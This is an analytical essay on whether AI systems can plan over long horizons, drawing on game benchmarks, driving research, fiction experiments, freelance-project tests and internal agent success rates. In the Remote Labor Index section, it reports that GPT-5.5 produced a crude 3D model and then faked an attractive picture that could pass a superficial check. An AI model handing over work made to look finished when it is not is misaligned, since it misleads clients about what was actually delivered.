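$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes a level with three times as many actions as that player scores 11% on it. A model that finished every level with five times as many would still score 4%, so models that scored below 1% probably left most levels unfinished.

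By the end of the year, the best models had solved the benchmark:

| Model | Date (2026) | Official or standard harness | With reasoning kept between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | – | 100% |

The December figure comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who also reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. Entries in that competition are open source and run offline.

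The last column shows how much of the difficulty came from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's harness kept it and used compaction instead of cutting off older text. OpenAI describes the improvement as a tripling, so the two scores in the table may come from different sets of games. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-6 Astra, which was tested both ways at the "high" reasoning setting. It scored 54.8% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

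Nearly all of Astra's failures in the standard harness were therefore not evidence that it couldn't plan. But memory and planning are hard to separate completely, because the reasoning a model loses may include its plan. A player who forgets the plan after every move has to make a new one each time, and may dither like the chess network in a won position.

Vision seems to have mattered less in these games than in Pokémon. With a harness made for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's explanation is that the model could perceive the games but the harness's strategies didn't transfer. This is plausible, though the harness may also have made its own game easier for the model to perceive.

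Some of the progress may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark's format was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model.

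GPT-6 Astra's results are still the best evidence from games that a language model can plan in an unfamiliar situation. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by trial and error. ARC Prize observed it writing down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and using them to plan its actions. This written reasoning probably helped Astra play, even though Kambhampati warns that such reasoning can be a poor record of how a model found its answer. Astra had no guide to these games, and it played much worse when its earlier reasoning was removed.

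### What winning leaves open

Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions. By that definition, AlphaZero, Kasparov and the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues all have the goal of checkmate. The definition is designed not to depend on how they choose their moves. The same queen sacrifice could come from a tree search, from look-ahead inside a network, or from a judgement the network learned from Stockfish's earlier searches.

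Whether a program searches matters when conditions change. A program that searches can apply a new rule to every line it examines, although its estimates of the resulting positions may be out of date. A network that has only learned Stockfish's scores would need to be trained on new scores. The Chess960 results show this weakness, which wouldn't be visible in the network's results in ordinary chess.

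The systems that can play these games without search learned to do so from huge numbers of finished games or scored moves. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, each with an indisputable result. A company has nowhere near that many completed ten-year strategies to learn from, and no engine like Stockfish to score its options in 50 milliseconds. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial counterexample, because Astra hadn't practised those particular games. But their rules stay fixed, and the player soon finds out whether a level is complete.

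Barak and Edelman's argument relies on people with AI assistants keeping up with AI strategists, and chess gives a reason to doubt that they will. They note that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would no longer add anything. Barak and Edelman expect running a company to be different because the world is less predictable than a chessboard, but chess results can't test this.

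## Driving and whether a long activity can be judged moment by moment

Whether driving can be judged moment by moment depends on which part of driving one means and how long a moment is. A driver going from Paris to Marseille spends seven or eight hours at the wheel and makes thousands of small decisions. Most of them, such as braking for a lorry or letting a motorcycle past, seem to concern only the next second or two. If so, one could judge the driving one moment at a time, and Barak and Edelman do count driving as short-term.

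### Three levels of driving

John Michon, a Dutch psychologist, divided driving into three levels in work published in 1971 and 1985. At the strategic level, drivers decide whether, when and where to go, and by which route. At the tactical level, they overtake, merge, change lanes and choose a speed. At the operational level, they steer and brake, mostly without thinking. BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, gives Michon's time scales as milliseconds for operational functions, seconds for tactical ones and longer for strategic ones.

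Normally each level determines the task for the one below. The route to the airport requires a left turn at the next junction, and the turn requires a certain movement of the wheel. Michon suggested in 1985 that a lower level can also affect the one above it. For example, a driver who can't reach the exit lane in time has to change the route.

Michon uses "strategic" for decisions about the trip, whether or not they involve a strategy in the sense of early steps that help later. Deciding to visit an aunt is strategic in his sense, even if the driver doesn't look far ahead. A driver who speeds up on a slip road to fit into a gap ten seconds later is following a small strategy, but at the tactical level.

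Engineers use the three levels to define what a self-driving car has to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the "dynamic driving task" as all the operational and tactical work of driving in traffic. The definition excludes strategic functions, such as scheduling the trip and choosing destinations and waypoints, because it classes these as the user's decisions even when navigation software helps.

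Level 5, the highest grade in the standard, is for a system that can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could. One example is a car whose owner sends it to an airport to collect family members. The owner decides where and when the car goes, so a car can count as fully automated without planning the trip.

### One merge, second by second

Judging single moments can mislead even without the strategic level. Suppose a car comes down a slip road at 15 m/s (54 km/h) to join motorway traffic moving at 30 m/s. The acceleration lane is 250 metres long. A human driver picks a 50-metre gap in the traffic and accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for ten seconds. After 225 metres, the car is beside the middle of the gap and matches the traffic's speed.

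A system that has learned to copy this driver accelerates slightly too gently, at 1 m/s². A tester puts it in the human's position, at the human's speed, at the start of each second, and measures how far apart the two would be a second later:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times(1.5-1)\times 1^2 = 0.25 \text{ metres}$$

Few people would object to 25 centimetres. The system also stays in its lane, keeps below the speed limit and doesn't come close to another vehicle.

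If the system drives the whole merge itself, the shortfalls add up. After ten seconds it has covered only 200 metres and is moving at 25 metres per second. It is 25 metres behind the middle of the gap, level with the front of the next car, and is falling back another 5 metres every second. At that speed it will reach the end of the lane in two seconds. It can still make an emergency stop, but then it has to start from a standstill to join traffic moving at 108 km/h.

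If the lane were 500 metres long, the same gentle acceleration would be fine, because the system would reach the speed of the traffic after about 340 metres and could use a later gap. The best action in the first second depends on the length of the lane, so merging involves planning, under the view that planning begins where choices depend on each other.

However, the driver is planning only about ten seconds ahead. Once the car is safely on the motorway, which gap it used makes almost no difference to the next hour. A long drive is therefore close to separable, but into episodes such as merges and junctions rather than seconds. The driver usually finds out within seconds whether an episode has gone well, so the length of a drive is a poor guide to how far ahead the driver has to plan.

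### How small errors compound

The system in the merge learned by imitation, which means training a model to do what an expert did in each recorded situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed why a model that makes few errors on the recordings can still drive badly.

Let $e$ be the average rate at which the copy departs from the expert's choice, measured in the situations the expert got into. A drive has $T$ steps, and each bad step costs at most 1. If every mistake were over at once, the expected cost would be $eT$. But a mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the copy has no example to follow. In the worst case it then does everything wrong until the end. The chance that it leaves the expert's path at some point is at most $eT$, and leaving costs at most $T$, so

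$$\text{expected extra cost} \le eT \times T = eT^2$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is 10 instead of 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the cost can be this high. Suppose the copy makes all its mistakes on the first step. It gets that step wrong 10% of the time, which averages 0.001 over the hundred steps, and it never recovers. The expected cost is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive, the cost is about 5, because a mistake halfway through affects only the second half. The chain view leaves this effect out because it assumes constant per-step reliability, whereas here the first mistake raises the error rate for every later step.

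The extra cost can be much smaller when mistakes are easy to recover from. Let $u$ be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the copy has an error rate of $e$ in the situations its own driving leads to, and not just in the expert's, the extra cost is at most $ueT$. With $u = 5$ and the other numbers as before, this limit is 0.5. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, aims for a low error rate in the copy's own situations by letting the copy drive, asking the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. It outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game.

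Many researchers concluded that pure copying, without such corrections, must do badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic. Let $q$ be the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere on the drive. The cost is then at most $qT$. The older argument allows $q$ to be as high as $eT$, so it grows with the length of the drive. Foster and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations limits $q$ however long each one is. Their bound is

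$$\text{expected extra cost} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total penalty a drive can incur, $N$ is the number of policies available to training, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the chance the guarantee fails. With a million policies, 14,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ at 5%, the copy loses at most about 1% of $R$, whether the drive has 100 steps or 10,000. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ if each step can add a penalty of up to 1, because $R$ then equals $T$, but it doesn't depend on length if the total penalty has a fixed limit.

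The conditions matter for driving. Training has to use the logarithmic loss, as most developers already do, which penalises the copy more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the expert's action. The copy has to use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. The expert's policy has to be among those the training can choose from, and the expert has to do the same thing every time in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can incur a penalty, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length of the task.

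Human drivers probably break both of these last conditions. The same person sometimes takes a gap in traffic and sometimes doesn't, and may be reacting to a glance from another driver that the car's cameras missed. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that longer runs didn't make the copy do worse relative to the expert. They also accept that copying is likely to be unstable in practice for reasons their theory leaves out. So the length of a task doesn't by itself make imitation fail, but a developer still can't infer from a low error on recordings that a car will merge safely.

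### Tests on recordings and tests in simulation

An open-loop test compares a system's decisions with a recorded drive, which those decisions can't change. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions move the car, and the system has to continue from wherever the car ends up.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared the two on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second forecast matches the human's route, while the closed-loop score covers such things as collisions, progress and comfort. Both run from 0 to 100. These are results with other vehicles reacting to the car in the closed-loop test:

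| Planner | Closed-loop | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a rule for following the car ahead | 77 | 38 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open, a network that ignores other vehicles | 54 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed, which adds a short search to IDM | 92 | 42 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 80 | 100 |

The planner with the best open-loop score received only the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. In one scenario it predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove the car, its small errors compounded and it left the road. IDM took a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road.

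IDM is a simple policy that is more than twenty years old. After a separate program has chosen the lanes to follow, IDM sets the acceleration from the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle in front. PDM-Closed looks ahead. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates all fifteen options for four seconds, and picks the best. This short search probably accounts for much of its lead over IDM, although PDM-Closed's scoring rule also closely resembled the benchmark's.

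IDM had an advantage too, because nuPlan's reacting vehicles follow a similar rule. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark's paper, warns that this may be unfair to other planners. But when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, IDM still beat PDM-Open by 76 to 50, so the advantage can't explain the whole difference.

A closed-loop test doesn't necessarily measure long-range planning either. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, and Dauner and colleagues say the closed-loop score depends mainly on short-term actions. The closed-loop test is a better measure of whether a system can handle the consequences of its own decisions over 15 seconds.

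Learned planners have improved since 2023, but the problem with open-loop tests remains. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between closed-loop results and either nuPlan's open-loop score or the average distance from the human's route. It proposes a test with a second stage, where the planner must also handle situations close to those its first decision could have led to. Scores on this test correlated strongly with closed-loop results, which makes sense because the second stage shows whether a planner can recover when it is slightly off course.

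Another approach is to score a planned route for safety instead of similarity to the human driver's route. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, does this while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, because no earlier study had systematically measured how well NAVSIM's scores predict closed-loop driving. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, safety-based scores seem to predict closed-loop driving better than distance from the human's route does, but they still rank some systems in the wrong order.

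The merge illustrates two of the reasons the survey gives for the mismatch. An open-loop test keeps returning the car to the human's situation, so the system never has to deal with being too slow. Open-loop tests also often mark down valid alternatives. An eight-second forecast would put the gentle system 16 metres behind the human, which is enough to notice, but the same score would penalise a driver who merged safely into the next gap back. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop scores should be treated as auxiliary evidence because they can't measure accumulating errors or recovery. Closed-loop results are also limited because they depend on how the simulator models the car and the other road users.

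### The record on real streets

Public roads avoid that weakness. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. About two-thirds of them were in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers:

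| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human rate for injuries of any kind, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark would predict 58.

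Waymo calculated these figures itself from crash reports it must file with federal regulators. Quartz (2026), writing about an earlier release of the data, notes that the research has been peer-reviewed, but also that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, since the American rate is a little over one per 100 million miles driven.

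The record is strong evidence about the operational and tactical levels. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. Crossing an intersection safely requires judging what other drivers will do over the next few seconds. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it isn't evidence about freeway merges.

A low crash rate is very weak evidence of good decisions at the strategic level, because a car can avoid crashing on a poor route or on a trip that wasn't worth making. Route choice could also account for part of the safety record. If the software avoids awkward junctions, the cars will have fewer crashes without driving any better, and adjusting the benchmark by area may not fully remove this effect.

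### Routing, charging and dispatch

In a driverless taxi service, the passenger decides where to go, and the company's systems can decide most of the rest. SAE International notes that a fleet may automate timing, route planning and even the choice of destination, for purposes set by whoever dispatches the cars. It lists selecting routes, dispatching cars, keeping them ready for service and providing remote assistance as fleet operations, separate from the dynamic driving task. A car without a driver may therefore still get help from a person elsewhere.

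Finding a route involves planning, since a slow street can be the best way to start if it leads to a fast road. Although this task is strategic in Michon's sense, it is one of the easier parts of driving to automate. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a method in 1959 that always finds the quickest route if the travel time on each road is known and doesn't change. Traffic does change travel times, but a navigation program can recalculate the route.

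Decisions about charging and dispatch can depend more on one another. Suppose an electric taxi has enough charge for one more trip at four in the afternoon. It can take a $15 fare now and charge during the evening rush, or charge now and earn $40 in the rush. Charging now earns nothing at first but $25 more overall. Across a fleet, one car's choices also affect the others, because the cars share a limited number of chargers and sending the nearest car to one passenger may leave another waiting.

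The system that steers the car doesn't have to make any of these decisions. A company could improve its dispatching software and earn more from the same cars without changing how they drive, and the improvement wouldn't show up in crash rates. To measure it, the company would have to compare earnings and waiting times over whole days, because charging a car at four can look like a mistake until the evening.

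## Creative work and whether a long piece is one product

A long drive splits into merges and junctions that hardly affect one another. The parts of a novel are much harder to separate, but readers get the whole book at once and can judge it. For that reason, Barak and Edelman count artists among the people with short-term jobs. If planning begins where choices depend on each other, though, writing a novel is a long-horizon task, because what the author establishes in the first few pages constrains the hundreds that follow. Films, video games and house designs are similar.

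### The clock in chapter 2

Suppose a detective story has thirty chapters. In chapter 2 the housekeeper complains that the hall clock is ten minutes fast. Later the guests, going by that clock, swear that the doctor was with them until ten past nine. The whole village heard the shot at five past. In chapter 30 the detective explains that the doctor had put the clock forward, left the guests at nine and reached the study in time to fire.

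A teacher who grades chapter 2 alone can judge whether the dialogue sounds natural and the house feels real. The housekeeper's mention of the clock adds almost nothing to that grade, and an editor working one chapter at a time might cut it. The mention matters because of chapter 30, and it works only if readers noticed it without thinking about it. Readers will solve the murder early if she makes too much of the clock, and the ending will seem unfair if she never mentions it. The best chapter 2 would also be different if the author decided that the cook was the murderer, so the task involves planning.

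Authors don't always plan this far ahead, though. Some write a whole draft before they know who the murderer is, then go back and add the clue. Nobody has read the draft yet, so the change takes only the author's time. A finished detective story therefore doesn't prove that its author planned the ending from the start, since revision can produce the same book.

Authors who publish in instalments can't repair earlier chapters. Charles Dickens wrote notes for the monthly parts of his later novels to work out what to reveal and what to hold back. When he died in 1870, he had finished about half of *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and readers have argued ever since about what happened to Drood. They can judge the prose of the finished half, but not how well the mystery would have worked.

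### A rhyme chosen in advance

Even two lines of verse can require some planning, because the second line has to make sense and end in a rhyme. A language model, which writes one word at a time, could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, but by then there may be no rhyming word that fits the sentence.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming verse. They expected it to improvise. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as a word or a rhyming sound, and traced which features influence which. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break,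 before the model had written any of the second line.

Because the copy is imperfect, the researchers checked the finding on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line as well as the end, so that the line led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they switched on the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

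"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the change made the couplet worse. But the model still wrote a sensible line leading to the word the researchers had chosen, which shows that it wasn't just picking a last word by its sound. In the carrot poem, the researchers also tried the change at other words, and it worked only at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the rest, or the method may have missed the plan. They say their tracing gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the requests they try, and that the published cases are successes. The plan also covered only seven words, so it is not evidence that the model could keep track of who the murderer is across a thirty-chapter novel.

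Still, a couplet is about as isolated as a task can be. The request contains everything the writer needs, and a reader can judge the result in seconds. If a model plans even here, we can't conclude that a task can be done without planning just because it is isolated.

### A page and a half of prose

The best-known comparisons of AI and human fiction use short passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested passages of up to 450 words in which writers with master's degrees in fine arts and three AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same degree and a group of college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

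When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers preferred the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a model on each author's books, and both groups of readers preferred the AI, the general readers by a wider margin. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

This is strong evidence that AI can write prose that readers like, but it doesn't show much about plot. A 450-word passage is half a percent of a 90,000-word novel. Readers could prefer the scene with the housekeeper in such a comparison with or without the clock.

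Testing whole novels takes far more of readers' time. At 250 words a minute, a person can read two such passages in under four minutes, but two novels take twelve hours. Studies of longer fiction have therefore mostly used short stories or single chapters, or replaced human readers with software.

In 2024 Yushi Bai and colleagues reported that models that could read whole books struggled to write more than about 2,000 words at once. They traced this to fine-tuning data that rarely included longer answers. After training on examples of up to 32,000 words, models could write more than 10,000 words.

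Kabir Ahuja, Melanie Sclar and Yulia Tsvetkov (2025) built a test for continuity errors. They altered a fact from the first act of a story, rewrote the later acts to fit the altered fact, and joined them to the original first act, so that the story contradicted itself. They then had a language model look for continuity errors in stories written by other models, and it found them more than twice as often as in the human-written originals.

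A contradiction isn't necessarily a failure of planning. If a character is left-handed in chapter 3 and right-handed in chapter 20, the author probably forgot, and good notes would have prevented it. A story can also be free of contradictions because so little happens in it. The missing clock would be neither a contradiction nor a lapse of memory, and a search for plot holes might miss it.

Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata (2025) came closer to plot by training a model to plan the next chapter of a real book. They rewarded a plan according to how much it raised the probability that a second model gave to the book's actual next chapter. People generally preferred chapters written from these plans to chapters written from an untrained model's plans. The method could even teach a model to mention the clock, since the real chapter 2 mentions it. But because the book's author had already looked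 ahead, the model could learn this without working out the reason for the clock, just as the chess network learned from Stockfish's scores without working through the lines itself.

These experiments used models that are now old. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to make something impressive to show his readers. From that single request, the model produced a video with a twist ending, which Mollick puts at the level of a human expert making a film with code alone. Like the detective story, the video needs earlier scenes that prepare for its ending. However, this is one person's opinion of one short film, and the model could have revised the early scenes before handing it over.

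### Whole projects for real clients

Freelance work allows a larger test, because clients pay for complete products. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that people had already completed, in fields such as video, animation, architecture, product design and games. The researchers, mainly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200.

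The researchers left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team. The remaining work fits Barak and Edelman's definition almost exactly, because someone can judge it as soon as it's finished.

Three people compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. In 2025 each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards, as one would expect if a design's value isn't the sum of its parts. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is likely when judges reject nearly everything.

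The best score has risen very quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the latest ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The best result rose from six projects to about 99 in thirteen months.

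Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By July the testers allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. They also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work and send it back for changes. The first scores therefore probably understate what the models of 2025 could do. The model also matters a great deal, since GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% under the July conditions, less than half of Fable 5's score.

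### Bad drawings, broken files and changing houses

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues sorted the agents' failures into four overlapping groups. They found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%.

Most of the poor quality looks like a lack of craft. Agents submitted childlike drawings made of simple shapes, robotic voice-overs, and web games that worked but had amateurish graphics. Many also couldn't see or hear their own work well enough to find the faults. An agent might have an excellent plan for a game and still draw badly. Technical failures, such as a corrupted file, can also ruin a project no matter how well it was planned.

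Unfinished work is harder to classify. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. The testers had supplied Google's Veo 3, which generates clips of about eight seconds, so these agents may have handed in a single clip. An eight-minute film would take about sixty clips, and the agent would have to decide beforehand what happens in each and how the characters should look throughout. The agents may have failed to plan this, or they may have run out of time or money.

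The inconsistencies most resemble the problem of the clock. In one case, a house looked different from one view to the next. An image generator draws each view separately, so nothing ensures that they match. An architect usually follows a small strategy of building a 3D model first and producing every view from it. This takes hours during which there is little to show the client, but the views then match automatically. Mazeika and colleagues saw inconsistencies especially where agents had used AI generation tools, which suggests that some agents chose the wrong method at the start.

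For one of the July submissions, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. Anyone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. On another project, a redesigned engagement ring, Claude Fable 5 did much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional, which is a fault of craft that foresight would not have fixed.

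Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for the newest models. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranking page still gave the 2025 percentages in July. Welingelichte Kringen reports that projects with many files that must match are still the hardest, but this may be based on the old analysis. It would be useful to know whether Fable 5.2 still fails mostly because its drawings are bad or because its drawings of the same house don't match.

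The time a project took professionals was a poor guide to how hard it was for AI agents. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by that time, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. If projects were chains of equally reliable steps, the rate should have fallen. The evidence is limited, because even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, which leaves few successes in each group. A plausible explanation is that many of the hours went on fiddly details, as Brand and Burnham thought after looking at the ten public projects. A freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of some earbuds with five animations, for example, but a computer can do some kinds of detailed work in minutes. Conversely, a skilled musician can transcribe music quickly, but current agents often can't do it.

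The brief also contains part of the plan. In one July project, the client asked for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied the recorded voice-over. The recording determines what happens and in what order, so the animator mostly has to find a good picture for each sentence. An author who starts a detective story with only a title has much more to decide.

### Judging the book and writing it

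A finished detective story can therefore be an isolated product even though writing it was a long-horizon task. Barak and Edelman could accept this and keep their argument, because their doubts concern strategies that nobody can assess in advance, and a reader who has finished the book can see the whole strategy and its outcome. If an AI wrote superb detective stories, that would show more than skill at small, separate jobs, but it would not be evidence that AI could run a company for ten years.

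Counting the book as an isolated task assumes that the judge examines the whole product. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The center says this happened because a proper check requires opening the files in professional software and using it competently, which AI agents still do badly. A judge who sees only the picture of the bathroom has examined just part of the product, like someone who grades a book on chapter 2 alone.

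An experimenter could help separate foresight from later repair by asking an AI to write thirty-chapter detective stories under two conditions. In one, each chapter is final once delivered. In the other, the AI can revise any chapter until the end. Readers would say whom they suspect after each chapter and, after the last, whether the solution was fair. If the stories written without revision were much worse, most of the plotting in the others was probably repair. The experimenter could also tell the AI who the murderer is before it starts, naming the doctor in half the stories and the cook in the rest, and check whether early clues, such as a fast clock in chapter 2, change with the murderer.

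## Whether success on isolated tasks predicts success on long work

Freelance projects come with a brief and a client who can judge the result, but work inside an organisation is usually less clear-cut. Lee points out that tasks there often depend on other tasks and people, that goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

Some people conclude from high scores on test tasks that AI will soon handle long work, while others conclude from failures at long work that AI can't plan. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on the tasks their staff give to AI agents, so we can now check both conclusions without relying only on benchmarks.

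### What researchers at OpenAI and Google delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them during their work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

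A November post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), extended the figures to October:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' odds of success rose about 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer tasks, so the agents improved at least as much on the longer ones.

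METR's curve gives rough time horizons for these rates. Drawn through the middle of each range, it crosses 50% at about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. But it crosses 80% at about 13 minutes in March and only 16 minutes in October. The agents got much better at work that takes hours, but not much more reliable at work that takes minutes. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes.

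In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's full chart and a comparable chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment, so its agreement with the rough curve is partly luck. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results predict.

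Naam compares these lengths with METR-style horizons, which he estimates from a general score of model capability. The estimated horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work, though they may be correct about the benchmark.

### Reasons to distrust the gap

Part of the difference depends on whose time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam reports that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the estimates for OpenAI and Google assume someone who already knows the company's code, a 16-minute task there could take more than two hours on METR's scale. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four.

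Researchers also make ambiguous or impossible requests, and an agent's tools sometimes break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but nobody knows how often a human colleague would have satisfied the same requests on the first attempt. METR's tasks are much less likely to include impossible ones, because people have completed most of them.

OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain some of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more of that work, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. But as agents improve, researchers may also trust them with harder three-hour tasks than before, which would hide some of the progress.

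In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so "success" does not always mean that the agent worked alone.

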